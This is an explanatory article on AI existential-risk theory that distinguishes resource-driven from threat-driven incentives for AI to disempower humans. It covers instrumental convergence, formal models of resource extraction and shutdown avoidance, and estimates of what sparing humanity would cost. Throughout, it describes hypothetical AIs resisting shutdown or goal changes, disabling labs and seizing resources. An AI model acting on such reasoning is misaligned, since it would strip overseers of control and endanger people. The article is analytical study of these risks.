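# Resource-driven and threat-driven incentives for AI to disempower humans

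## What the two motives are and how to tell them apart

Researchers who study the long-term risks of artificial intelligence (AI) mostly give one of two reasons why a highly capable system might take control away from people. Under the resource motive, the system wants something that humans hold, such as computing hardware, energy, money or land. Under the threat motive, it wants to stop humans from switching it off, fighting it or building another system with different goals. A measure that weakens one motive may leave the other untouched, because the resource motive depends on what humans have and the threat motive on what they can do. The two motives often lead to the same prediction, however, and many authors treat them as one.

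Experts disagree about whether any AI will ever have either motive. In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment* (2024), the philosopher Adam Bales notes that Yann LeCun has dismissed the existential threat as "preposterously ridiculous", while Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with him for their work on AI, take it seriously. Bales guesses that AI will not seek power insatiably, partly because he expects people to act against the risk. The distinction between the motives is useful even to sceptics, who also need to know which argument to answer.

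### Disempowerment, misalignment and takeover

Bales distinguishes two senses of "power". A party has power over others if it can get them to do things they would not otherwise do, and power to act if it can do a broad range of things. An AI can gain power to act without taking any from humans. For example, a researcher who finds a cure for cancer grows rich, and the patients gain as well. So the claim that AI will become powerful does not by itself show that humans will lose power. That conclusion needs a further step, and the two motives are the main candidates.

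Bales describes several forms that human disempowerment can take. Domination means that someone holds illegitimate power over people, so a basketball coach who directs a willing team for its own good does not dominate it. Incapacitation means that people lose the capacity to build flourishing lives, for instance because they can no longer get food or shelter. Disenfranchisement means that humanity loses its influence over the course of civilisation. One form can occur without the others. Bales imagines humans who keep control of most of the Earth's resources while AI systems build a civilisation across the rest of the Milky Way. Daily life on Earth may go well in this scenario, but humans have no say in most of what happens.

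Both motives could lead to human disempowerment, a lasting loss of humans' ability to decide what happens to them and to the world. Extinction would cause that loss, but it could also happen without anyone dying. Takeover is a narrower term for one or more AIs seizing effectively all power without human consent. Humans could also be disempowered if a small group of people used AI to subdue everyone else, or if the world became too complex for humans to steer.

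A misaligned AI has goals that conflict with what its developers or humanity intend. It need not be malicious or conscious. Saying that an AI has a goal, or wants something, means that it systematically chooses actions that make some states of the world more likely than others, which is roughly how AI Impacts' *Argument for AI x-risk from effective malign agents* defines goal-directedness.

Both motives are instrumental incentives, which are reasons to do something because it helps with a further goal. Bostrom's *The Superintelligent Will* (2012) gave the standard account of why such incentives might be widespread. Its "instrumental convergence thesis" is that some intermediate aims would make an agent more likely to succeed at a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. An AI that calculates digits of pi and an AI that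 manufactures paperclips have unrelated final goals, but both do better with more computers and worse if someone unplugs them.

### Two answers to one question

Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes both motives in a short essay, *But why would the AI kill us?*. He assumes a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human in almost every field, that is wholly indifferent to humanity, and asks why it would not leave people alone. His first answer is that living things contain energy and matter. As Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, put it, humans are "made of atoms" that the AI can use for something else. His second answer is that humans who have just built one superintelligence could build another, which might cause the existing AI real trouble even if humans alone could not. Soares thinks either answer would be sufficient on its own.

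Other texts do not separate the two motives. *Without fundamental advances misalignment and catastrophe*, a report from January 2024, argues that a powerful misaligned AI would come into conflict with people. The heading of the relevant passage is about control of limited resources, and the passage begins with the point that humans and the AI both want resources. It then adds that humans may be among the largest threats to the AI because they can fight back, and concludes that the AI would have strong incentives to disempower them "in order to prevent them from disempowering it". That conclusion depends only on the threat. Competition for resources may explain why the two sides are in conflict, but the passage does not establish whether the AI would still act against humans who could not fight back, or against humans who had nothing it wanted.

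Some arguments don't need to distinguish the two motives. Dung's argument in *The argument for near-term human disempowerment through AI* needs only the premise that disempowering humanity is useful for a large range of misaligned goals, and either motive would make that premise true. AI Impacts, a group that studies the long-term effects of AI, does distinguish them, but links each to a speed. In its summary of the case for extinction-level risk, an AI might destroy humanity rapidly because humans oppose its goals, or AI systems might gradually come to control the future as they accumulate power and resources. The motives don't require this pairing, since an AI could respond to a threat slowly, by spending years quietly weakening the institutions that are able to shut it down, or gain resources quickly, by seizing a country's data centres in an afternoon.

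The distinction goes back to the early literature. Omohundro (2008), in *The Basic AI Drives*, treated self-protection and resource acquisition as separate drives, and expected both in sufficiently advanced AI of any design unless someone explicitly counteracted them. Omohundro's *AGI-08 Talk* (2009) illustrates them with a chess-playing robot that resists being turned off because it could then play no more chess, and seeks space, time, energy and matter because more of these would serve almost any goal. Bostrom also gives self-preservation and resource acquisition their own sections, and brings them together only at the end, with a footnote on humanity: "Human beings might constitute potential threats; they certainly constitute physical resources." Both drives are broader than the motives discussed here, since self-protection covers fires and hardware faults, and resource acquisition covers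 asteroids that nobody owns. They give an AI reason to disempower humans only where humans pose the danger or hold the resources. Political theorists draw a similar distinction. Thomas Hobbes wrote in *Leviathan* (1651) that people attack one another for gain, safety and reputation, and theorists of international relations such as Charles Glaser separate "greedy" states, which want to expand for reasons other than security, from "security-seeking" states, which may still expand because they fear their neighbours.

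### Two tests and four cases

Two thought experiments show which motive is at work.

Suppose the AI could gain nothing from anything humans hold, such as their computers, power stations, money and land, but humans could still use these things, including against the AI. If the AI would still have a reason to disempower humans, that reason is the threat motive.

Suppose instead that humans keep everything they own but cannot switch the AI off, change its goals, attack it or build a rival. If the AI would still have a reason to disempower them, that reason is the resource motive.

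The earlier supposition makes human holdings useless to the AI, but they must remain useful to humans. If the test took away all human computers, humans would also lose the means of building a rival system, and both motives might vanish together. Human labour also counts as a holding. Bales says an AI could have two reasons to seek power over people, to direct their work and to stop them from interfering. Wanting their work is a resource motive, even though the AI would have to control people, and not just things, to get it.

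The two tests yield four cases.

| Does a reason remain if human holdings are useless to the AI? | Does a reason remain if humans can do nothing to the AI? | Motive | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | Yes | Resource only | An AI beyond the reach of any human countermeasure clears farmland for solar panels and data centres |
| Yes | No | Threat only | An AI with its own hardware and power supply disables the laboratory that plans to change its goals |
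| Yes | Yes | Both | Soares's indifferent superintelligence, which can use our matter and would rather not face a second superintelligence |
| No | No | Neither | A system whose only goal is to advise, within the next minute, on a single stock trade |

On the resource-only case, Bales argues that an AI with a sufficiently large and open-ended goal might deprive people of what they need to live, even if they posed no threat and offered no opportunities. He also gives the stock-trading example, where the goal is so narrow in time and scale that it calls for few resources, and the AI is unlikely to need to seize control of civilisation to protect it.

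The tests identify reasons, and an AI may have a reason without acting on it. It might want human land and fear human engineers, yet attempt nothing because it would lose too much if a takeover failed. Or it might have two weak reasons that outweigh the risk only in combination. If we asked whether that AI would attempt a takeover, the answer in both thought experiments would be "no", because each removes one of the reasons, even though the AI has both motives. The question therefore has to be whether the AI still has any reason to disempower humans.

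If an AI would still want to disempower humans who had nothing it could use and could do nothing to it, its motive is not instrumental. In a reply to Soares beneath *But why would the AI kill us?*, AI safety researcher Paul Christiano mentions the possibility that AI systems "may just not like humans very much". Such an AI would need separate treatment, because it would want the same thing however poor or weak humans were.

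### What blurs the line

A single act can serve both motives. An AI that seizes a data centre gains computing power and also deprives humans of a place to train a rival. If it takes money from a government, it could fund its own projects and would leave the government less to spend on defences. An observer who saw only the seizure could not tell which motive was behind it.

An AI might also want resources for protection. Bostrom points out that a superintelligence could spend additional matter and energy on backup systems and perimeter defences. Suppose an AI wants humans' steel to build a wall. If humans are the only danger the wall would keep out, the AI would stop wanting the steel once humans were harmless, so this is a threat motive even though it looks like a resource motive. If the wall is meant to keep out other AIs, the AI would still want the steel, so its motive towards humans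 is a resource motive.

A resource-driven motive can also make humans a threat to an AI. An AI that wants a power station may have to deal with the people who guard it. The guards are a threat, but the motive is still resource-driven, because there would be no conflict with them if the station were useless to the AI.

Fear of a rival system is harder to classify, since much of what makes a rival dangerous is that it would claim resources. Two AIs with different plans for the same matter and energy cannot both carry them out in full. Shutdown is similar, because it matters to the AI only through what it would stop the AI from achieving. The threat motive therefore always depends on something the AI wants to protect, such as an unfinished task, a stock of hardware or an expected share of the future, but the AI does not have to want what humans hold. Bales describes this form of the motive as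 an AI seeking power over humans to prevent threats to power that it has "otherwise acquired". An AI may have bought its computers honestly and not want anyone else's, and still have a reason to remove the people who could turn them off.

### Harm as a side effect

An AI could also ruin humanity without either motive. Soares observes that if an AI enclosed the sun to collect its energy, the biosphere would freeze whether or not the AI had any use for it. Christiano thinks it is more plausible, and more important, that the by-products of very rapid industrial growth would wreck the Earth's climate. In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, Ryan Greenblatt distinguishes deaths that make a takeover easier or help the AIs keep power from deaths that their industrial expansion would cause, for example by boiling the oceans.

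Harm to humans is a side effect if the AI's plan would go no worse were they to escape it. For example, an AI whose factory overheats the planet gains nothing from the deaths the heat causes. If the AI needs the land under a city for its factory, however, removing the residents helps its plan, so it has a resource motive in the full sense. Taking sunlight is somewhere in between, because humans depend on sunlight but don't control it. An AI that intercepts it in space takes nothing that humans control and doesn't need them to lose control of anything.

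Harm to humans might not remain a side effect for long. In *John Clark Levin's Shortform*, Levin objects to Greenblatt that humans would fight back, and thinks explosive industrialisation is unlikely to kill them while they remain passive. This seems right if the expansion is slow enough for people to notice. Once they understood what the construction was doing to the climate, they would try to stop it. An AI that began with no interest in disempowering anyone would then have a reason to take away their ability to resist.

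## The resource motive: what humans hold and what taking it is worth

*Humans evolved to be selfish, aggressive, and greedy*, an online reply to a common objection, argues that an AI need not be greedy to want resources, because matter and energy help with almost every goal. Whether it would take resources from humans depends on what humans have and whether the AI could do as well by buying them, sharing them or finding them elsewhere.

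### What humans hold

An AI at an early stage runs on hardware that belongs to someone else and acts mainly through computer networks. It could use things that human economies already supply, such as processors, electricity and people's work, but it has no use for a mountain range. An AI with its own factories and robots would need less from the economy and could use land, living matter, sunlight and eventually the whole planet.

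| Stage | Holding | Can the AI buy it? | Can it share it with humans? | Can it find it elsewhere? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | Computing hardware | Yes, or rent it | Yes, by taking turns | Only by building its own chip factories |
| Early | Electricity | Yes | Only by splitting the supply | Yes, from new power stations |
| Early | Money | It can earn it | Only by splitting it | No, because money has value only where people accept it |
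| Early | Legal title | Yes, through a person or company that can own property | Yes, through leases and joint ownership | No, because human courts give it force |
| Early | Labour | Yes, for wages | Yes | Yes, once robots can do the work |
| Early | Access to accounts, networks and buildings | Sometimes, if the holder agrees | Yes | No |
| Late | Land | Yes, while a property market exists | In part | Yes, on other planets and moons |
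| Late | The biosphere | Only the parts that someone owns | Not if the AI burns it for fuel | Yes, as a source of energy |
| Late | Sunlight | No one sells it | Yes, by leaving some for Earth | Yes, from other stars |
| Late | The planet's matter | Only the parts that someone owns | Only what humans can live without | Yes, from the Sun, asteroids and other planets |

Money and legal title are claims on other people that have value only while banks, courts and sellers honour them. An AI that overthrew these institutions would destroy much of what it had gained. While it needs money, it has a reason to keep the human economy running, although it might try to control that economy from within. While it needs human labour, it has a reason to keep workers alive and able to work, but not to keep them free. Both needs weaken once the AI has spent its money on factories that can build robots.

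Access is different because humans can withdraw it. A password for a power company's control system lets an AI use the electricity only until someone changes the password. An AI that relies on access therefore soon has a threat motive as well.

At the early stage, humans control nearly all the resources that an AI on Earth could use, but at the late stage they control hardly any. In *The Edges of Our Universe*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2021) estimates that humanity commands about 12 trillion watts of power. The sunlight that reaches Earth carries more than ten thousand times as much, and the Sun's total output is about two billion times what reaches Earth. The Sun also contains the vast majority of the mass within four light years of Earth, as *On eating the sun* points out.

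### When an agent strips a region it does not value

A powerful AI might seem to have no reason to take what humans hold if nearly all valuable resources are elsewhere. The physicist Frank Tipler has argued that resources are so abundant that powerful agents will leave humanity alone. *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016) uses a mathematical model to examine this and similar claims.

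The model is a universe of separate regions, with a single agent that can act in all of them. At every time step, the agent chooses one action for each region. That action and the region's current state determine its next state.

The agent also has a stock of resources, such as energy, matter or a technology. Before it acts, it divides this stock among the regions, and each region's share determines which actions the agent can take there. Some actions use resources up, some leave them intact and some yield new ones. The agent's stock for the next step is whatever comes back from the regions plus anything it kept in reserve. The agent can always halt, which requires no resources.

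The agent assigns a value to the final state of each region and adds these values up. It chooses whichever feasible sequence of actions gives the highest total. It is *indifferent* to a region if it assigns the same value to every state that region could be in. It acts there only to get resources for use in other regions.

The remaining ingredient is what Benson-Tilsen and Soares call a *cheap lunch*, a course of action in one region that may need resources to start but causes no permanent loss of them, and that yields something new at least once. Their example is solar panels, which take energy to make and later return more.

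Suppose humans live in region *h* and the agent is indifferent to *h*. Let *u* be the highest value it can achieve in the other regions without drawing on *h*, and suppose a cheap lunch in *h* would supply what it needs to achieve a higher value, *v*, in those regions. Benson-Tilsen and Soares prove that every optimal strategy then extracts resources from *h*. A strategy that takes nothing from *h* achieves at most *u* elsewhere, which is less than *v*, and the final state of *h* adds the same amount whatever happens there.

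Some concern for *h* doesn't change the result if the agent has more to gain elsewhere. Let Δ be the difference between the values it assigns to the best and the worst state of *h*. The agent still extracts resources whenever

*v* − *u* > Δ.

This answers Tipler, because the condition does not depend on how much else the agent has. Abundance would protect *h* only if the agent had so much that more resources could no longer improve any outcome it valued. Even then, an indifferent agent would have no reason to refrain, and some of its optimal strategies would still take from *h*.

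The theorem guarantees only that the agent takes something. To show how much it might take, Benson-Tilsen and Soares describe a toy world, the Bit Universe, in which every region is a row of cells marked 0, 1 or X. The agent can burn a 0 or a 1, which yields one unit of energy and turns the cell into a permanent X. It can also spend a unit of energy to change a 0 into a 1 or the reverse. It wants as many 1s as possible, and values them more in some regions than in others. If it places no value on 1s in region *h*, and the other regions contain at least as many 0s as *h* has cells, every optimal strategy burns all the cells in *h* or all but one. If it does value 1s in *h*, it sets some cells to 1, burns others and leaves at most one 0. Humans who cared about a particular pattern of 0s and 1s in *h* would probably lose it in both cases.

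The model barely represents human resistance. It has only one agent, so people appear in it as part of a region's state, like rocks and rivers. Their resistance can only make extraction use more resources, so that an action in *h* returns less than the agent put in. The agent knows exactly what each action will do, so it never risks a failed takeover. The people in *h* also can't attack its hardware in another region or build a rival there, because regions affect one another only through the agent's stock of resources. Benson-Tilsen and Soares mention representing the agent's death as a state in which its actions stop having any effect, but they call such devices "somewhat ad hoc". The model therefore isolates the resource motive almost completely, but it leaves out most of what might deter an agent from acting on it.

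That omission limits what the model can establish about trade. The agent trades with the people in *h* only while trade yields more than taking would. Benson-Tilsen and Soares accept that trade may well be easier for a machine that is not much more powerful than humanity as a whole. Their prediction that the agent will take rather than trade applies to a machine that can rearrange *h* "in a manner that humans cannot prevent". For any weaker machine, whatever the agent loses in overcoming resistance has to be subtracted from *v*, and the model provides no way to estimate that loss.

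### The Sun and the biosphere

In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Soares applies the same reasoning to Earth. He considers the objection that Earth has so little energy, compared with the rest of the universe, that an AI would mine asteroids instead. He answers that the AI can harvest both the Sun and the biosphere, and that the biosphere is worth harvesting if it contains more energy than the AI must spend to get it. He adds that a little extra energy could speed up the AI's thinking or its space probes, which might then reach more galaxies before the expansion of the universe puts them out of range.

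The biosphere holds a modest amount of energy. According to Benson-Tilsen and Soares, an average square metre of land receives about 10⁷ joules of sunlight a day and carries about 10⁸ joules of chemical energy in living matter. Burning the biosphere would therefore provide a one-time supply of energy equal to about ten days of sunlight on the same land. The Sun emits that much in well under a thousandth of a second, based on Ord's figure for its output. An AI that had already enclosed the Sun would gain very little from burning the biosphere, though an AI still confined to Earth might find the energy useful.

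The case for taking Earth's share of sunlight is somewhat stronger, because sunlight is a continuing supply of energy. Yudkowsky (2024), in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, imagines a superintelligence that surrounds the Sun with solar collectors (a Dyson sphere). If it left a gap for Earth's sunlight, it would lose about 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ of its energy, or one part in 2.2 billion. Yudkowsky compares this to asking the businessman Bernard Arnault, whose fortune he puts at $170 billion, for $77. Arnault could easily afford to give the money away, but that alone is no reason for him to do it.

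Yudkowsky also doubts that humans could buy the sunlight. The usual argument that they could relies on David Ricardo's law of comparative advantage, which shows that two countries can both gain from trade even if one is better at producing everything. In Yudkowsky's example, Freedonia makes both hot dogs and buns in less time than Sylvania does, yet trade cuts Freedonia's working hours from 26 to 25 and Sylvania's from 50 to 45. The calculation assumes that Sylvania keeps its land and people, so it doesn't show that Freedonia gains more from trade than it would from taking the land. To keep their sunlight through trade alone, humans would have to use it to produce more of what the AI values than the AI could.

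Readers of the essay objected to the comparison with Arnault. One estimated that he has given about $100 million to charity, roughly 0.1% of his wealth, and another pointed out that humans would only be asking to keep what they already have. These objections do not affect Yudkowsky's narrower point that being rich enough to afford a gift is not a reason to give it. But they show how much his argument depends on the assumption that the AI has no other reason to give.

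### How much sparing humans would cost

In a reply beneath Soares's essay, Christiano guesses that killing humans would get an AI between one part in a trillion and one part in a billion more resources. He thinks the main drawback of sparing them is delay, since keeping Earth liveable would slow the AI's industrial growth by "more like a month than a year". Redwood Research's Greenblatt thinks the delay would probably be less than a month and very likely less than a year, and that the AI would lose well under one billionth of the resources that AIs will eventually reach.

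Neither of them shows how a delay translates into a share of resources, but one can work it out from Ord's cosmology. Space is expanding at an accelerating rate, and distant galaxies are passing beyond the reach of anything that sets out from Earth, even at the speed of light. The part of the universe that is still within reach is a sphere with a radius of about 16.5 billion light years, and that radius shrinks by about one light year every year. The volume of a sphere is proportional to the cube of its radius, so when the radius falls by a small fraction, the volume falls by three times that fraction:

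annual loss ≈ 3 × (1 ÷ 16.5 billion) ≈ 1.8 × 10⁻¹⁰.

Ord puts this at about one part in 5 billion a year, or three galaxies out of some 20 billion. Dividing by twelve gives about one part in 60 billion a month.

| Delay | Share of reachable volume lost | Galaxies lost |
|---|---|---|
| One day | 1 in 1.8 trillion | Less than 0.01 |
| One month | 1 in 60 billion | About 0.25 |
| One year | 1 in 5 billion | About 3 |
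| One million years | 1 in 5,000 | About 3 million |

Christiano's range therefore corresponds to delays of between about two days and five years, and his guess of a month falls well inside it. Greenblatt's limit of one billionth is generous, since the loss from a full year's delay would be only a fifth of that.

The resources that humans would go on using hardly matter compared with the delay. Ord puts the power available to a civilisation that had spread as far as physically possible at about 4 × 10⁴⁶ watts. If an AI had that much power, leaving Earth its sunlight would use about 5 × 10⁻³⁰ of it. Leaving a gap in a Dyson sphere to let that sunlight through would be a noticeable loss only while the AI was confined to one star.

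These figures depend on several assumptions. Ord warns that his limits may not apply if the expansion of the universe is not accelerating. The proportional losses are much the same for spacecraft at any speed between 2% and 100% of the speed of light, but an AI whose spacecraft reached only about 0.2% might never leave the galaxy. Most of this analysis would not apply to it. The calculation also treats a month's delay on Earth as a month's delay everywhere, which may overstate the loss, because the AI could send its first probes ahead while the rest of its industry proceeded slowly. It further assumes that the AI values resources in proportion to their quantity and cares about the distant future as much as the present. The result would change if the AI could be satisfied with limited resources, preferred earlier gains, or was racing other AIs.

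Part of the loss from delay also falls outside the resource motive, since deaths from industrial heat would be only a side effect. But humans who controlled the land, air and water could refuse to let the AI use them for its industry, and the AI would then have to take control to avoid the delay. By these estimates, control over Earth's environment is worth about a month's head start to the AI.

### Indifference and slight concern

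Ord concludes that humans have little reason to hurry into space, since a year's delay would be worthwhile if it raised the chance of success by one part in 5 billion. The same calculation applies to a patient AI, so almost any other consideration could outweigh what it would lose by waiting.

A wholly indifferent AI has no such reason to spare humans. Let *g* be the share of its long-run resources that it gains by ignoring their survival, and let *k* be the value it places on their survival, as a share of the value it places on all the resources it could reach. It spares them if *k* is greater than *g*. For a delay of one month, *g* is about 1.7 × 10⁻¹¹. If *k* is zero, the AI ignores their survival, since even a tiny gain is better than none. If *k* is one billionth, the AI values their survival about 60 times as much as the resources it would gain by ignoring it. This is Benson-Tilsen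 and Soares's condition in different units, with *g* in place of *v* − *u* and *k* in place of Δ.

A proportionally tiny gain can still be large in absolute terms. On Ord's lowest estimate of the number of reachable stars, a quarter of a galaxy contains more than ten billion stars. An AI that wanted only stars would have no reason to give these up.

An AI might still spare people if removing them took more effort than it was worth. But if people would die as a by-product of rapid growth, killing them would take no extra effort and preventing their deaths would, so an AI that ignored humans would kill them.

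Christiano concludes that the argument should be about whether an AI would care slightly about humans, because even a tiny preference would outweigh the gain in resources. An AI with a slight preference for human extinction would act on it for the same reason. To show how little one part in a trillion is, he converts it into about $100 a year for all of humanity. People willingly spend far more than that on preserving the environment and on respecting gods they are fairly sure don't exist.

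What an AI with slight concern for humans would do for them depends on how slight that concern is. Greenblatt thinks that preserving Earth's environment would take more resources than keeping humans physically alive, which would take more than scanning their brains and running them as software. Preserving the environment would probably still take less than one billionth of the AI's resources, and running people as software might take about one trillionth. An AI with very little concern might therefore boil the oceans and keep people in a shelter. Feeding them would take little energy. Yudkowsky calculates that a human body runs on about 100 watts, so 800 gigawatts would be enough for everyone alive, a small fraction of the sunlight that falls on Earth.

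### Whether slight concern is likely

Soares does not dispute that an AI that wanted to spare humans would need few of its resources to do so. In *But why would the AI kill us?*, he argues that making a very capable AI care even a tiny bit, in a way that survives its own reflection, is almost as hard as the entire problem of giving it the right goals. Christiano thinks this is far too confident. He argues that preferences form in messy ways, and that an AI could come to care a little about the civilisation that created it in many ways. He knows of no example of an intelligent system that would reliably not care at all. He could accept a probability as low as 50% that an AI would care slightly, but not as low as 10%.

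They are closer than this suggests. When Christiano presses him, Soares says it is moderately likely that an AI would care slightly about something that resembles humans. But he expects the AI to build an improved imitation of us, and he counts that as killing us. He compares this to people who decide to protect nature and then redesign it so that wild animals no longer suffer. *Niceness is unnatural* gives a reason to expect such distortions. Human kindness depends on many details of how our minds work, and a very different mind would probably fill in those details differently, so that we would not recognise the result as kindness. The Bit Universe illustrates the same danger, since an agent that valued region *h* by its own standard still rearranged almost all of it.

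A reader of Yudkowsky's essay objects that an AI might care about humans a little, but not enough to keep them alive. If an AI would pay one dollar for your survival while its industry is taking the Earth apart, air and food become expensive products that one dollar won't cover. The objection is sound in principle, but if Greenblatt's prices are roughly right, it applies only to an AI whose concern is well below one part in a billion. Another reader imagines a much later AI for which humans are only one of many predecessors, all with an equal claim on its generosity.

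An AI that doesn't care about humans might still have outside reasons to spare them. Greenblatt suggests that aliens who do care about us could offer it something in return for sparing us. He also mentions acausal trade, in which agents that never communicate benefit one another because each expects the other to reason the same way. Soares finds it plausible that an AI would store scans of human brains and sell them to aliens, but he dismisses one theory of cooperation between agents who never meet as "mumbojumbo".

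The participants' estimates of the chance that an AI would keep humans alive differ widely. Greenblatt thinks there is perhaps an 85% chance that it would have some small motivation to do so, from any source. He puts the chance that a small motivation would not be enough at about 20%, for instance because the AI never gets round to such a minor priority, which leaves roughly 70%. A reader who shares his framework puts the total at 10–15% at most. That reader attributes only 1% to the AI's own preferences, reasoning that developers who had succeeded in making an AI care about actual people would probably have prevented the takeover as well.

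There is too little evidence to tell which estimate is better, since humans are the only species whose concern for weaker creatures anyone has observed at length. Christiano's argument makes complete indifference look like a strong assumption, because a single stray preference out of billions would refute it. But the preference has to be for the survival of the people who already exist, and neither Christiano nor Greenblatt gives much reason to expect that particular preference.

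Even if they are right, slight concern would protect people's lives much better than their power. Greenblatt counts a motivation of more than one part in a thousand as large, and thinks there is perhaps a 30% chance that an AI would have one that large. An AI that valued humans at one part in a thousand would give up a thousandth of the reachable universe for them and keep the rest, so humanity would survive but have almost no say in the future. The resource motive for disempowering humans is therefore far stronger than the resource motive for killing them.

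To let humans govern Earth alone, an AI would have to give up little more in resources than it would to keep them alive. An AI that cared slightly about humans and otherwise thought only about resources could allow this. Its main reason to refuse would be what humans might do with their freedom, such as building another superintelligence.

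## The threat motive: shutdown, resistance and rival systems

The threat motive covers three dangers to an AI. Humans could switch it off or change its goals, fight back once it acts against them, or build a rival system. These dangers come from different groups of people and threaten different things, so a step that protects the AI from one may not protect it from the others.

### What the AI stands to lose

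An AI that humans switch off can no longer contribute to its goal. An AI that wants to see a disease cured loses little if researchers are about to find the cure without it, but one that wants to fill the solar system with telescopes probably loses everything. Changing an AI's goal can be worse than shutdown, because the altered system keeps the AI's abilities and may use them against the original goal. For an AI that wants to preserve a forest, being retrained to sell timber is a greater threat than being turned off.

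Only a small group can do either of these things, mainly the developer's staff, the owners of the hardware and any government that can give them orders. The AI could be safe from this group without taking any power from the rest of humanity. It would be safe if it had a copy running beyond the group's reach, could rely on a promise from them, or they lost their access to it. Once it had finished its task, it would have nothing left to protect.

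Resistance starts only when an AI does something that people want to stop. *Extinction Risks from AI* (Kovarik, van Merwijk and Mattsson, 2024) notes that humans would probably object to many changes to their environment even if they could survive them, and that this could give an AI a reason to wipe them out in advance. The AI could lose its plan and the equipment the plan depends on. Many more people could resist the AI than could shut it down, since resistance could come from armies or from anyone able to cut a power line. But instead of wiping people out, the AI could drop the part of the plan they object to, compensate them, fortify its sites, or disarm only the forces able to hurt it.

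How far an AI would have to go to protect itself from humans depends on its strength. In a comment on *But why would the AI kill us?*, Christiano suggests that killing most humans might be the easiest way for a weak AI to win a conflict. Such an AI might carry out threats to make people back down, and killing them might be its only way to be sure they were harmless. He thinks even a moderately advanced civilisation could do much better, using far less than one trillionth of its resources to reduce the chance of serious trouble from humans to far less than one in a billion.

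A rival system could destroy the AI or take a share of everything it hopes to gain. Humans too weak to threaten the AI themselves could still build such a rival, because the rival may be far more capable than they are. The builders need not be hostile to the AI or even know that it exists. The AI could remove the danger by controlling the hardware a rival would need, influencing the goals people give to new systems, or becoming too powerful for any new system to threaten.

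### A model of the shutdown threat

Saklakov (2026), in *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question*, compares what an AI can expect if it stays under human control with what it can expect if it takes over. The AI receives a reward *r* at every time step while it is running. It values later rewards less, so a reward one step away is worth γ times as much to it as the same reward now, where γ, the discount factor, is between 0 and 1. At every step under human control, humans may turn the AI off for good with probability *p*, the shutdown risk, after which it receives nothing.

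The chance that the AI is still running after *t* steps is (1 − *p*)ᵗ, and a reward at that point is worth γᵗ*r* to it. The sum over all future steps is

value of staying = *r* ÷ (1 − γ(1 − *p*)).

If the AI takes over, it pays a one-off cost *C* and earns nothing during that step. From the next step onwards it receives *r* for ever, with no risk of shutdown:

value of takeover = γ*r* ÷ (1 − γ) − *C*.

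In Saklakov's main example, γ is 0.99 and *p* is 0.01. Staying is then worth 50.25*r* and takeover 99*r* − *C*, so takeover pays if it costs less than 48.75*r*, the reward from about 49 steps. With the same γ and other levels of risk, the two formulas give these results:

| Shutdown risk per step | Value of staying | Takeover pays if it costs less than |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100*r* | Never pays |
| 0.01% | 99.02*r* | Never pays |
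| 0.1% | 91*r* | 8*r* |
| 1% | 50.25*r* | 48.75*r* |
| 10% | 9.2*r* | 89.8*r* |

If humans never shut the AI down, takeover doesn't benefit the AI at any value of γ. It would lose one step's reward, plus *C*, and gain nothing. Because *r* is the same before and after takeover, winning brings the AI no extra land, hardware or energy, only safety from shutdown. The model therefore isolates the threat motive, much as Benson-Tilsen and Soares's model isolates the resource motive.

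The result also depends on the AI's patience. If takeover is free, it is worthwhile only when γ is greater than 1 ÷ (1 + √*p*), which is about 0.91 for a 1% risk per step. An AI with a γ of 0.5 would not take over for free even at a 50% risk per step, because it would give up a certain reward now for later ones it hardly values. Saklakov does not say how long a step lasts, so the same γ can describe very different AIs. An AI that discounts by 1% per step is patient if a step lasts a year, but if a step lasts a day, the AI values a reward a year from now at less than 3% of the same reward today.

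Several of Saklakov's assumptions favour takeover. One is that takeover always succeeds. If a failed attempt led to shutdown, the AI in the main example would need a slightly better than even chance of success for takeover to be worthwhile, even if it had no other downside. Saklakov also treats the risk of shutdown as fixed, whatever the AI does. In practice people shut systems down because of how they behave, so an AI could lower its risk by behaving well and would raise it by preparing a takeover. Saklakov keeps the AI's incentive fixed even in a two-player game that lets humans strike first.

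Kovarik and colleagues propose conditions that a model must meet to help judge whether a powerful AI would wipe out humanity. A model in which the AI simply chooses between actions labelled "help" and "harm" fails, because it assumes what it ought to explain. In Saklakov's model, the AI has an action called "confront", which succeeds by definition. The model can therefore show what an AI would choose if it had that option and cared only about its reward, but not that a real AI would find a way to take over, or what the takeover would do to people.

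### How many goals make shutdown a loss

Saklakov's AI has a goal that yields nothing after shutdown. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) studies how common such goals are. Its agent moves between a fixed set of states, and the agent's reward at each step depends on its current state. This is a Markov decision process, the standard mathematical model of reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards. An optimal policy is a way of acting that collects as much reward as possible.

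"Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power" proves that optimal policies have this tendency in environments with certain symmetries, including many where someone can shut the agent down or destroy it. Power here means roughly the reward the agent could expect to collect from its position, averaged over the goals it might have. In these environments, most reward functions make it optimal to keep a range of options available.

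Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), explains that optimal policies "tend to" take an action if it is optimal for most reward functions. "Most" is defined by shuffling any given assignment of rewards among the states in every possible way and counting how many of the shuffled versions favour each action.

A small example shows why an agent would avoid shutdown under most possible rewards. Suppose an agent must choose whether to spend the rest of time off, in a library or in a workshop. The rewards for these states are 1, 2 and 3, in some order. There are six possible orders, and "off" has the highest reward in two of them, so the agent avoids shutdown in the other four. If there were 99 places to go instead of two, it would avoid shutdown in 99% of the possible orders. This happens because "off" is only one of the available states, not because anything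 about being off makes it unattractive.

The general theorem applies when two actions lead into separate parts of the environment, and the futures available after the first include a relabelled copy of all the futures available after the second. At least as many shuffles then favour the first action as favour the second, whatever the discount factor. In one of the paper's examples, an agent can enter a room on the left, enter a room on the right, or shut down. The room on the right offers slightly more ways of moving about, so "right" does at least as well as "left" on most shuffles. Shutdown has only one future, which is staying shut down, so both rooms do at least as well as shutdown on most shuffles.

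This result supports one part of the threat motive, the claim that many possible goals give an agent a reason to avoid shutdown. It gives much less support to the resource motive, because Turner and colleagues only conjecture, by extrapolation, that far-sighted agents tend to accumulate resources at the expense of other agents. Saklakov's description of their theorem as covering "almost all" reward functions is too strong, since a third of the orders in the three-state example favour shutdown.

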